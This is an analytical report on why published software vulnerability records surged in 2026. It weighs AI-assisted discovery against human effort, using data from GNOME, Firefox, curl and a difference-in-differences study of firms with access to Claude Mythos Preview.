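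But few projects are like OpenClaw. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 advisories that GitHub had reviewed from January to 23 September 2026, compared with at most 3,693 in any full year from 2023 to 2025. OpenClaw accounted for 629 of the 2026 advisories, more than any other project, but that is only about 9% of the increase over the highest of those annual totals.

New kinds of software have added somewhat more. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), Google tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, including 782 in frameworks for running AI agents. All issuers published about 26,100 more records in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Even if all 1,500 were additional records from those months, they would account for only about 6% of the increase. People wrote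 some of this AI-related software, and AI also writes ordinary applications, so these vulnerabilities only partly overlap with those in AI-written code.

The ages of discovered bugs are also evidence against new code as the main cause. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of bugs at least ten years old rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, whereas a flood of new flaws would have lowered it. Their dated records come mostly from the Linux kernel, though, so this is weak evidence about young GitHub projects, where AI-written code is probably more common.

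If Zhao's multiple is right, flaws in AI-written code account for roughly 9% to 18% of the growth in monthly records between January and March. The monthly total grew by another 11,300 between March and November. For AI-written code to explain half of that increase, the number of records from it would have had to reach 17 to 33 times the March level implied by Zhao's multiple. Nothing in the available data suggests growth that fast, but the radar's public count stopped too early to rule it out.

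On this evidence, confirmed AI-written flaws made up less than 1% of the March 2026 total, and the actual share was plausibly around 4% to 9%. The share for all new bugs must be higher, since people also kept writing flawed code, but it can't be calculated because most recent records don't give the date a bug was introduced.

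## Measuring human security effort

People can also find more vulnerabilities by looking harder. A company can hire more security staff, a government can pay for audits, and people who read about AI finding flaws may decide to try it themselves. Epoch AI raises this "increase in the amount of interest in discovering bugs" as a caveat about the 2026 spike.

Michael Catanzaro, who handled security reports for the GNOME desktop software, makes a related argument in GNOME's *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026), a blog post from October. Catanzaro considers AI the main cause of GNOME's rising CVE count but not the only one, because maintainers have also become a little better at flagging issues as security problems. The post also gives results for a bug bounty that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency sponsored for three GNOME libraries:

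| Year of report | GNOME CVE records | Bounty reports | Bounty reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | none | none |
| 2024 | 37 | 26 (from June) | 14 |
| 2025 | 97 | 150 | 33 |
| 2026 | 141 (to September) | 122 (to 23 February) | 24 |

The number of records nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, when few AI systems could search code by themselves. The new bounty could account for up to 14 of the 24 additional records. It explains much less of the later growth. If each accepted report led to one record, records from outside the bounty rose from 64 in 2025 to 117 in the first nine months of 2026.

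The human effort behind these numbers includes checking and recording flaws as well as searching for them. Catanzaro personally requested the CVE identifiers but has now stopped tracking new reports, and expects the count to fall drastically because nobody else volunteered.

### What the available measures miss

Nobody records how many hours people around the world spend looking for vulnerabilities. Analysts have to use substitutes:

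| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Distinct finders | People who searched and found nothing, in-house teams without individual credits, hours worked |
| First-time finders | Whether they are new to security research or only new to CVE credits |
| Reports received | Whether the reports are valid, and all searching by the software's own developers |
| Bounty payments | Unpaid searching, salaried staff, changes in the reward per flaw |
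| Staff and budgets | Outside volunteers, and how much of the time went on searching instead of fixing |

The number of finders is an especially tempting measure, but it depends on success as well as effort. Let S be the number of people who search and P the chance that a searcher finds at least one flaw that earns a credit. The number of finders is

F = S · P.

If 10,000 people search for vulnerabilities each year and 10% of them succeed, there are 1,000 finders. If a better tool raises the success rate to 26%, there are 2,600 finders, even though no more people are searching and nobody is working longer hours.

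Bounty payments have the same problem. GNOME's programme paid €183,900 for 71 vulnerabilities, with awards from €500 to €7,500. If AI had let the same researchers find twice as many flaws of the same kind, the payments would have doubled without any extra human effort.

Finder counts also barely reflect work inside companies. A credit to "Google" adds one finder whether five people or five hundred worked on the search. Some in-house work never reaches the CVE List. According to GNOME, developers of the WebKit browser engine fixed far more security flaws in 2026 than before, but the number of CVE records for WebKit's own code did not rise. Apple generally creates records for flaws that outsiders report, and less often for those its own developers find.

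### Finder counts in 2025 and 2026

Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders in the CVE records of January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. Finders with no credit in earlier records received 70% of the credits in 2026. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%.

The 70% is a share of credits, not of finders. About 38,600 records from 2026 name at least one finder, so newcomers received at least 27,000 credits. Even if all 10,326 finders were new, they would have averaged 2.6 credits each, which is quite productive. A few very prolific newcomers could account for much of this average, and some of them may be companies or AI systems.

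The number of records that name a finder grew by a factor of 2.1. If the number of credits grew at the same rate, credits to newcomers nearly tripled, while credits to finders with an earlier record grew by about 30%. Newcomers would then account for almost 90% of the growth in credits.

Some of these newcomers may be experienced researchers. Lbath and colleagues treat each credited name as an identity and call it first-time if no earlier record since 2018 has credited it, so a researcher who starts using a different handle counts as new. GitHub's backfill could have the same effect, because it may give someone who has reported flaws for years a first CVE credit.

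The 2018 starting point, by contrast, tends to lower the first-time share over time, because people in later years have had longer to earn an earlier credit. This may explain part of the decline up to 2025, but not the jump in 2026.

A more serious limitation is that these data miss most of the rise, because only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder. The growth rates imply that about 18,400 records named one in the same months of 2025, so records without a named finder rose from roughly 21,300 to 51,200. That accounts for about 60% of the total increase. Many of these records come from vendors that search their own code, so the finder counts are weak evidence about the part of the industry that grew fastest.

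GitHub's figures cover reports instead of published records. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) states that vulnerability reports on GitHub rose fourfold in January to March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of unique reporters "more than doubled". Anthropic had not yet announced Claude Mythos Preview, so publicity about that model can't explain the increase in reporters, although earlier news about AI discoveries might.

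Projects that changed where they accept reports may have added to GitHub's numbers. The curl project, for example, sent its reporters to GitHub in February and back to the bounty platform HackerOne in March. People who had reported curl flaws for years could therefore appear as new GitHub reporters in February.

### Records per finder

The number of records that name a finder, R, is the number of finders, F, times the average number of records per finder:

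R = F · (R / F).

From January–October 2025 to the same months of 2026, R rose by a factor of 2.1 and F by a factor of 2.6. Records per finder (R/F) therefore fell by about 19%, from about 4.6 to 3.7.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so that each factor gets its own share of the growth:

ln(2.1) = ln(2.6) + ln(0.81)

0.74 = 0.96 − 0.21, allowing for rounding.

On a naive reading, the growth in the number of finders explains the whole rise in records. It contributes about 130% of the rise, and the fall in records per finder subtracts nearly 30%. If AI had made researchers much more productive, one might expect records per finder to have risen.

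But the average can fall even if every experienced researcher becomes more productive. Suppose 1,000 researchers find five flaws each in the first year, for a total of 5,000. In the second year they find seven each, an increase of 40%, and 1,600 newcomers find about 2.2 each, for a total of about 10,500. There are now 2.1 times as many flaws found but 2.6 times as many finders, so the average has fallen by about a fifth, from five to about four.

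GitHub's data give a different result. If reports rose fourfold and the number of reporters doubled, reports per reporter also doubled, and each factor accounts for half of the growth on a log scale. Since the number of reporters "more than doubled", it accounts for somewhat more than half. The two results need not conflict, because AI makes it easy to send many reports, and only some of those become CVE records.

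### When AI brings in the people

If AI is what allowed new people to start finding vulnerabilities, then "more people" and "AI" are not competing explanations for the rise in discoveries. Someone who can't read C code can now ask a model to search a C library, write a program that triggers the flaw and draft the report. That person adds one to the number of finders, but would have found nothing without the tool.

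A simple example shows how much depends on where the extra effort came from:

| | Hours of searching | Flaws found per 100 hours | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| With AI | 20,000 | 2 | 400 |

The observed hours and finds don't show how many finds AI caused, because that depends on why people worked the extra 10,000 hours. If AI tools drew those people in, people would have found only 100 flaws without AI, so AI caused 300 finds. If the hours were paid for by a security budget that a government had already approved, people would have found 200 flaws without AI, so AI caused 200 finds.

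Comparing months with equal effort to isolate the effect of AI would show only the doubling from 1 to 2 finds per 100 hours. That comparison excludes any effect AI had by bringing in people, so it underestimates AI's total effect whenever AI increased effort.

News about AI complicates this further. Someone might read about Mythos Preview, get interested in security and then find a flaw by hand. They would have used no AI in the search, but they would not have been searching if the model did not exist. Whether this find counts as a causal effect of AI depends on whether the comparison is with a world without the model or one in which people have heard of it but can't use it.

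It seems likely that AI tools, and not publicity alone, account for much of the increase in first-time finders. In July, GNOME (2026) reported that vulnerability reports not discovered by AI had become "moderately unusual", though reporters rarely disclose their use of AI. curl's maintainers say that all of the hundreds of reports they received in recent months involved AI to some extent. But both projects infer this partly from the style of the reports, and a person can find a flaw by hand and have a model write it up. Both are also open-source projects written largely in C, which may attract more AI searching than other software.

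Better data could separate the possibilities:

- A survey of a random sample of first-time finders could ask when they started, how many hours they searched, what prompted them and which parts of the search AI did.
- Bounty platforms could publish the number of accounts that submitted any report, including those whose reports all failed. This would be closer to the number of searchers, S, though it would still leave out people who never submitted anything.
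- Daily counts of new reporters could be compared with the dates of news stories and model releases. Any newcomers who arrived in the days after the Mythos Preview announcement, for example, had heard the news but mostly had to use other models.
- A trial could give a strong model to half of a group of volunteers, chosen at random, and record everyone's hours and finds. The difference in hours would measure how much the tool increases effort, and the difference in finds would measure its total effect on the group.

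Existing finder counts provide none of this. Even a rise in the number of finders reporting bugs to one company is ambiguous, because established researchers may have switched from studying another firm's code.

### Firefox and Chrome

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how hard it is to separate human effort from model ability. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, which Mozilla published in May 2026, attributes the increase in bugs found to both better models and better techniques for using them. Mozilla had earlier tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on high-risk code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical at scale.

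In February, Anthropic reported an initial set of flaws to Mozilla. After fixing them, Mozilla's engineers built a harness, which is software that gives a model instructions and tools and runs it repeatedly. The harness was built on their existing fuzzing systems so that the model could create and run test cases to check whether a suspected bug was real. The engineers first watched the model work and adjusted its instructions, then ran many copies in parallel, each on its own virtual machine and assigned to one file.

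Besides the search itself, the engineers had to choose targets, remove duplicates, assess the bugs and get the fixes released. They developed this process with Claude Opus 4.6 and could then switch to Mythos Preview with little extra work.

Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. The April fixes came from several sources:

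| Source of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | about 37 |
| Outside reports | 41 |

The AI system therefore accounted for about 345 fixes, or just over 80%. Fixes from the other two sources also rose, to about 78 together, roughly three times the usual monthly total in 2025. Some of the outside reporters probably used AI, though, and some of these bugs may have been waiting for a fix since an earlier month.

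Several of the bugs were old. One in the code for an HTML element that labels a group of form fields was 15 years old, and one affecting XSLT, a language for transforming documents, was 20. Mozilla gives ages for only two of the twelve bugs it describes, and it chose the twelve somewhat arbitrarily, so we can't tell from them what share of the 271 were old.

Mozilla reports that more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and that others built the system, assessed bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. It mentions "long days over the last few months" but gives no hours or computing costs, so readers cannot calculate how many bugs were found per hour of work before and after the new model. Much of the work was fixing the many bugs the model had found, which makes those hours a result of the rise rather than an independent cause.

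The engineers' work on the harness is different, because it did help find bugs. The harness would have been of little use with the earlier models, and Mythos Preview would presumably have found fewer bugs without it. To separate the effects of the model and the harness, Mozilla could run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in both an early and a current version of the harness, with the same files and computing budget. The jump from 60–70 fixes in March to 423 in April does not separate them, because the model and the scale of the search both changed.

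CVE records capture very little human security effort. Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff find, so three CVE identifiers covered 316 internally reported bugs in Firefox 150. A count of bug finders based on those records would hardly change, despite a large increase in both effort and discoveries.

Google similarly says that investment at Chrome rose as the models became more capable. The 1,072 security fixes in Chrome versions 149 and 150 therefore resulted from both better models and more resources. Outsiders cannot estimate how much each contributed unless Google publishes its staff time and computing budget.

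### curl

curl's history is unusually useful because its maintainers publish how many reports they receive and how many are valid. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, explains why the project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. More than 15% of submissions in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% from the start of 2025.

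People were already putting more effort into finding vulnerabilities before AI had much effect. After the bounty had run for about five and a half years, Stenberg attributed a growing number of mostly minor findings to "more people looking harder for problems now than in the past". By then the programme had made 69 payments to 27 people, including 25 payments to one researcher, Harry Sintonen. Most of the valid findings came from people who had studied the code closely or written their own fuzzers.

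During 2025 the project received many more reports, but few were useful. In July, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of submissions were obvious "AI slop", plausible-looking but worthless AI output. Three or four people checked each report, and each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Because only 5% of reports were valid, the team had to check 20 reports for each real vulnerability, which took 30 to 240 person-hours.

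The reports curl received improved abruptly in March 2026. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, that 15–16% were real vulnerabilities and that almost all involved AI. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*).

The number of confirmed vulnerabilities is the number of reports times the share that are valid. What seems to have caused the increase depends heavily on the starting year:

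| Comparison | Growth in reports | Growth in valid share | Growth in confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to spring 2026 | 2 times | about 3 times | about 6 times |
| 2024 to spring 2026 | 4–5 times | about the same | 4–5 times |

The rise since 2025 comes more from better reports than from additional ones, while the rise since 2024 comes almost entirely from additional reports. AI seems to have made bad reports easy to produce in 2025 and good ones easy to produce in 2026, so report counts would be a misleading measure of useful effort across those years.

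Ending curl's bounty may also have raised the share of valid reports by discouraging people who were only after money. GNOME similarly received much worse reports through its paid programme than through its ordinary channels. Stopping payments should have reduced the number of reports, but the number doubled. A measure of effort based on curl's bounty payments would have shown a fall to zero.

In *Scrutinize our assessments* and other posts from 2026, Stenberg says that most reports to curl come from people who had never submitted anything to the project. Publicity also influences where researchers look. When curl announces a batch of vulnerabilities, an "army of AI-using researchers" gives the fixes to their models and looks for similar mistakes. The announcement creates the interest and AI makes it easy to act on, so attributing the resulting finds to only one of them would be artificial.

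The amount of human effort is known for a few searches of curl. In June 2026, a security engineer from Trail of Bits finished a week dedicated to curl, presumably using OpenAI's models. The week's work produced 22 issues, of which the project had so far confirmed one as a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week June 12, 2026*). With the same information about many searches with and without AI, analysts could directly compare finds per week of work.

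Other searches need almost no human effort until someone has to check the results. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he submitted them as separate issues over several days to avoid overloading the team. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected the other four. By then they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, up from an average of perhaps twelve a year. They had also begun to reject more of the very minor cases, so the total would have been even higher had their standard stayed the same.

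Checking security reports now takes up much of the maintainers' time. In May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them and working 50 or more hours a week in total. This is a large increase in human effort, but it is a response to the flood of reports and did not cause it.

The curl project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. It published 18 vulnerabilities with its June release and ten with the next, in September. It fixed 22 in the October release, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Other projects whose security teams Stenberg belongs to saw little slowdown in reports over the summer. The September dip therefore probably reflects curl's pause in accepting reports more than any drop in searching, and is weak evidence of a decline in AI discovery.

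## Comparing firms with and without access to a stronger model

The histories of Firefox and curl show each project before and after better models arrived, so they can't separate the models' effect from everything else that changed in the same months. Comparing firms with and without the model over the same period makes this easier, because general changes should affect both groups. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave some firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, while its terms barred others. Mosk compared how many vulnerabilities each group disclosed.

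### How difference-in-differences works

The method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the group with access and subtracts the change in the group without, which stands in for what would have happened to the first group anyway. Here is an invented example:

| | Disclosures before | Disclosures after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with access | 100 | 240 | 2.4 times |
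| Firms without access | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times |

In absolute numbers, the first group gained 140 and the second gained 10, a difference of 130. But a group that starts twice as large would normally add more in any case, so it is more sensible to compare growth factors. If the firms with access would also have grown 1.2 times without the model, they would have disclosed 120 vulnerabilities. They disclosed 240, so access doubled their disclosures. Logarithms turn this division into a subtraction:

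ln(2.4) − ln(1.2) = 0.875 − 0.182 = 0.693,

and e^0.693 is 2.

The two groups can differ in size, but the method assumes that without the model their counts would have grown by the same factor. Nobody can check this parallel-trends assumption directly. If the count for firms with access would have grown by a factor of 1.6 anyway, perhaps because they were hiring more security staff, the effect of the model would be a factor of 2.4/1.6, or 1.5, instead of 2. The method also assumes that giving the model to one group does not change the other group's count.

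### Who had Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

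IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Mosk treats the twelve launch partners and IBM as the 13 firms with access. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from all its models, so none of them could join at any stage. Five firms (Tenda, TOTOLINK, Huawei, TP-Link and Foxit) account for about two thirds of the group's vulnerabilities.

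A second comparison group is 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe, Intel and SAP. Mosk uses them only up to May 2026, because some may have gained access in the June expansion.

The main comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch. It counts April as the first month of access, or May for IBM. For month-by-month estimates, Mosk uses February 2026 as the baseline because it was the last month before the partners had the model. The main estimate, however, counts March as a month without access, so it probably slightly understates the effect.

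The model changed during the window. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, but a weaker model answers cybersecurity requests sent to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic offered a less restricted version, Mythos 5, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

Three days later, a US government order forced the company to disable both new models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not affect Mythos Preview, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again by 1 July. The estimates for the summer may therefore include the effect of a newer model.

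### The effect on disclosures

Mosk's main equation is

log(1 + N) = α_firm + δ_month + β · (access) + error,

where N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products published that month. The α term absorbs each firm's usual level, and the δ term absorbs whatever raised or lowered disclosures at all firms in that month. "Access" is 1 for a firm with Mythos Preview from its first month of access and 0 otherwise, so β is the difference-in-differences.

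The estimate of β is 0.784, which means access raised disclosures by about 120%. Firms disclosed an average of 29 vulnerabilities per month before the launch, so the increase is about 36 per firm per month.

With only 13 firms in the group, ordinary standard errors can make a result look too certain. Mosk therefore also estimated the effect separately for each firm and tested whether the average of those estimates differs from zero. This test gave a 95% interval from about a 40% increase to about a 240% increase, with a p-value of 0.002. Eleven of the twelve procedures Mosk tried gave an interval entirely above zero.

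The figure of 36 is much lower than the actual rise. The average firm with access went from 29.2 disclosures a month to 115.5, a gain of 86. Chinese firms as a group went from 157 to 193 a month, so subtracting general growth explains little of the gap. Most of it comes from weighting. The logarithmic equation gives every firm equal weight, including JPMorganChase, which published no vulnerabilities, and CrowdStrike, which published almost none. The largest firms grew fastest, as some of Mosk's monthly averages show:

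| Firm | Group | Jan 2024–Mar 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | Jun–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Access | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Google | Access | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Apple | Access | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Linux Foundation | Access | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Tenda | Chinese | 41.5 | 49.0 | 29.8 |
| TOTOLINK | Chinese | 22.6 | 72.0 | 41.0 |
| Huawei | Chinese | 18.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Oracle | Other non-Chinese | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
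| Adobe | Other non-Chinese | 64.1 | 52.5 | 143.8 |

The Linux Foundation's figures evidently leave out the Linux kernel, which has hundreds of records a month.

Mosk also fitted a Poisson model to the counts themselves, which gives large firms more weight. Its coefficient of 1.136 means that disclosures roughly tripled, a gain of about 62 per firm per month. As a rough check, dividing the 4.0-fold growth at the firms with access by the 1.23-fold growth at the Chinese firms gives about 3.2. The "more than doubled" in Mosk's abstract fairly describes a typical firm with access, but the Poisson figure is better for estimating how many extra records access produced.

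Another weakness of the logarithmic equation is that it may remove too little of the general trend. The 262 Chinese firms outside the top five published only about 60 vulnerabilities a month in total, so at least three quarters of them published none in an average month. A firm that stays at zero shows no growth even if conditions have changed for everyone. When Mosk kept only the 27 Chinese firms identified by name, which are mostly larger, the estimated increase fell from 120% to about 90%.

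### What kinds of flaws, and who found them

High-impact vulnerabilities, those with above-median potential damage, rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level (95% interval roughly 1.7 to 3.8), an increase of about 23 per firm per month. This makes it unlikely that the firms were padding their advisories with trivial flaws, but the interval overlaps too much with the range for all vulnerabilities to establish a shift towards serious ones.

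The number of vulnerabilities present in many releases of a product rose by about 80%, slightly less than the total did. Mosk uses presence in many releases as a rough proxy for a bug's age. By this measure, there is no sign that access to the stronger model shifted these firms' disclosures towards older bugs, though a recent bug can also affect many versions if the product has frequent releases.

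The firms might also have been publishing flaws they had known about for some time. Mosk checked how long each identifier had been reserved before publication. The number of records that had waited more than 90 days did not increase, and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22. This rules out a sudden release of old reservations. It is much weaker evidence against a backlog of flaws found internally, because vendors often reserve identifiers for those only around the time of the fix.

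The most serious problem for reading all of this as an effect of access is in Mosk's breakdown by finder. These are monthly averages per firm with access:

| Finder | Before | After | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 3.9 | 31.9 | 32% |
| Outsiders | 17.9 | 54.0 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 | 26% |

The firms' own teams found eight times as many vulnerabilities as before, as one would expect with a powerful new search tool. But reports by outsiders also tripled, and independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview. Some of those outsiders may work for Anthropic or another firm with access, and access may have helped firms process reports faster. It seems more likely that many outsiders were using public AI models on famous products. Over the same period, vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products credited to independent researchers rose by only about a quarter.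 Outside interest therefore grew much faster at the firms with access, and that difference is included in the method's estimate of the effect of access.

A more cautious estimate uses only the internal finds. These rose by 28 per firm per month, or by 35 if flaws that a vendor's own advisory lists without crediting anyone also count as internal. The higher figure is close to Mosk's 36, but it comes from a different calculation and includes any growth in internal searching that would have happened without Mythos Preview.

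### Would the two groups have grown alike?

Anthropic did not choose the firms at random. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), access went first to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers. The launch partners are all American, mostly very large, and make software that attackers target heavily. The equation removes constant differences like these, but the firms might also have been about to grow faster.

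Mosk tested this in several ways. The first, a placebo test, repeated the comparison as if the launch had happened in April 2025. The estimate was −0.034, with a 95% interval of roughly −21% to +18%, so firms with access do not regularly pull ahead of Chinese firms in spring. The test can't rule out another cause that was new in 2026.

The months just before the launch are less reassuring. Relative to February, the monthly estimates for earlier months ranged from −0.48 to 0.03. Mosk notes that they are jointly insignificant (p = 0.19), but that is a weak test with only 13 firms, and −0.48 is more than half the size of the estimated effect of 0.784. Mosk also extended the data back to January 2024 and included a separate trend for the firms with access, which had been growing about 1.8% a month faster than the others. Removing that trend lowers the estimate only to 0.687, which is still about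 a doubling.

Another possible cause is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which Chinese firms could not use either. Poleg, in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, shows that serious disclosures from twenty large vendors were already climbing in February and March. Mosk added a separate term for the firms with access from February onwards:

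| Model | Extra growth from February | Further growth from access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 57% | 63% |
| Poisson | 20% (not significant) | 182% |

The logarithmic version attributes much of the growth to the earlier date, and its 95% interval for Mythos Preview is 3% to about 160%. But the partners already had Mythos Preview in March, so the February term also includes some of its effect. The true split is probably between the estimates in the two rows.

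### China's disclosure rules

Using Chinese firms solves the problem of leaked access, but China's disclosure rules could distort the comparison. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days. It also forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists or to share them with foreign organisations other than the vendor. If these rules stay constant, they don't bias the comparison, because they lower the Chinese count both before and after the launch. But if the authorities had tightened them in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the effect of access would look too large.

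Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46. Outside issuers, which don't need a vendor's cooperation, published 123 a month, up from 99, so the outside issuers' share hardly changed. More independent researchers were also credited with finding flaws in Chinese products. None of these figures would reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

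A change in recording is a more concrete concern, because it lowered the count for the Chinese comparison group just as disclosures at the firms with access were rising sharply. VulDB, an independent issuer that supplies 44% of the Chinese firms' CVE identifiers, issued 172 for Chinese products in April but only 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months. If it had issued 172 in each of those months too, Chinese disclosures would have grown about 1.6 times instead of 1.23, and the rough ratio of 3.2 would have fallen to about 2.4. This is a harsh assumption, because April was unusually busy, and the effect is still more than a doubling.

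### The comparison with firms outside China

The estimate is much smaller when the comparison group is the 26 large non-Chinese firms, which don't have these problems. It is 0.339, or an increase of about 40%, with an ordinary 95% interval from −5% to +107%. The test based on the separate firms gives a p-value of 0.031.

Part of the gap is due to timing, because this comparison covers only two months after the launch, when the effect was still growing. In the comparison with the Chinese firms, the monthly estimates were 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of access and between 0.48 and 1.06 after that.

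Mosk's comparison group of 26 firms "without access" also included Oracle, Cloudflare, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, which all had the model. Oracle announced that it had access to Mythos Preview and to OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models, and credited Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with finding flaws that its April database updates fixed. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had tested the model on more than fifty of its code repositories by 18 May. The four banks were testing it by 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026).

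This contamination biases the estimate downwards, but perhaps not by much. The four banks published no vulnerabilities before or after the launch. Cloudflare averaged one a month before it and none in April and May. Oracle affects the estimate more, partly because it published patches in both April and May, while its quarterly releases fell in only two of the six earlier months. But Oracle is one of 26 firms, so even a tenfold apparent rise there would lower the estimate by only about 0.09. Other firms in the group may have been among the 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

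Firms without Mythos Preview could also react to the news about it. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft announcement leaked in March and shares in several security companies then fell by 5% to 11%. Four of those companies (Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta and Tenable) are in Mosk's comparison group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, describes many outside organisations scanning their own code with public models because of the programme. If that raised disclosures in the comparison group, subtracting that group's growth in disclosures removes part of the programme's total effect.

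### Outside researchers

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. They had no access to Mythos Preview, but some now competed with vendors that did. Mosk measured each researcher's exposure by the share of their 2024 finds that were in the 13 firms' code, and tracked their finds from January 2025 to September 2026.

After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected from the trend among researchers with no such exposure (95% interval: 7% to 80% fewer). Exposed researchers reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and they were as likely as before to find something in a given month. Mosk concludes that they moved to code the model had not reached.

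The 57% is a relative figure. Outsiders' reports to the 13 firms still rose, roughly doubling among people with a credit in 2024 and quadrupling among newcomers. The shift is also small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on these firms' code, it comes to one fewer find each every two years, or about 40 fewer a month in total.

Some of this would have happened anyway. People who found most of their bugs in one firm's code in 2024 tend to find a more ordinary mix of bugs later. Mosk left a gap before the launch to reduce this problem, but the exposed researchers' advantage in these firms' code was already shrinking during 2025.

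If researchers did move, some of them went to Chinese products. The vulnerabilities they found there raise the count for firms without access and make the effect of access look smaller in the main comparison. Even if displaced researchers accounted for the entire Chinese increase from 157 to 193 a month, removing it would raise the rough ratio only from 3.2 to 4.0.

### Fixes and exploitation

More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who fix flaws. For flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported, the time that vendors with access took to ship fixes did not rise relative to other vendors, and Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This comparison covers only flaws that the vendors fixed and disclosed, and most of the ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic reported in May were still undisclosed at that point.

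The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from 1.4% before the launch. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.07 to 1.8 points. Over three months, the fall was not significant. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, the fall was significant over three months but not over one. Mosk calls the decline suggestive.

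The share of published vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. Firms with access published about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. If a group's monthly total doubled from 380 to 760 while attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall from 1.7% to 0.9%. Mosk's count of exploited vulnerabilities did not change significantly, and the estimate is consistent with anything from a large fall to a rise of about 40%.

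The comparison with Chinese firms is particularly unreliable here because attackers exploited only eight of those firms' vulnerabilities within three months, compared with 59 at the firms with access. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also tends to arrive late, a median of 175 days after publication, so a one-month window misses most of it.

### What "access" bundles together

Firms in the programme received other help besides the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the firms could run very large searches without paying for them. They shared instructions and working methods, and used a common set of tools that mapped their code, ran many searches in parallel and sorted the results. Outside firms helped check findings. A firm that joins a high-profile programme is also likely to assign more of its own engineers to the work.

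Mosk has no data on credits used, hours worked or staff assigned. All of these arrived with the model at the same 13 firms, so the design can't separate their effects from the model's. For example, the same engineers with the same budget might have found only half as many flaws using Opus 4.6, or they might have found nearly as many.

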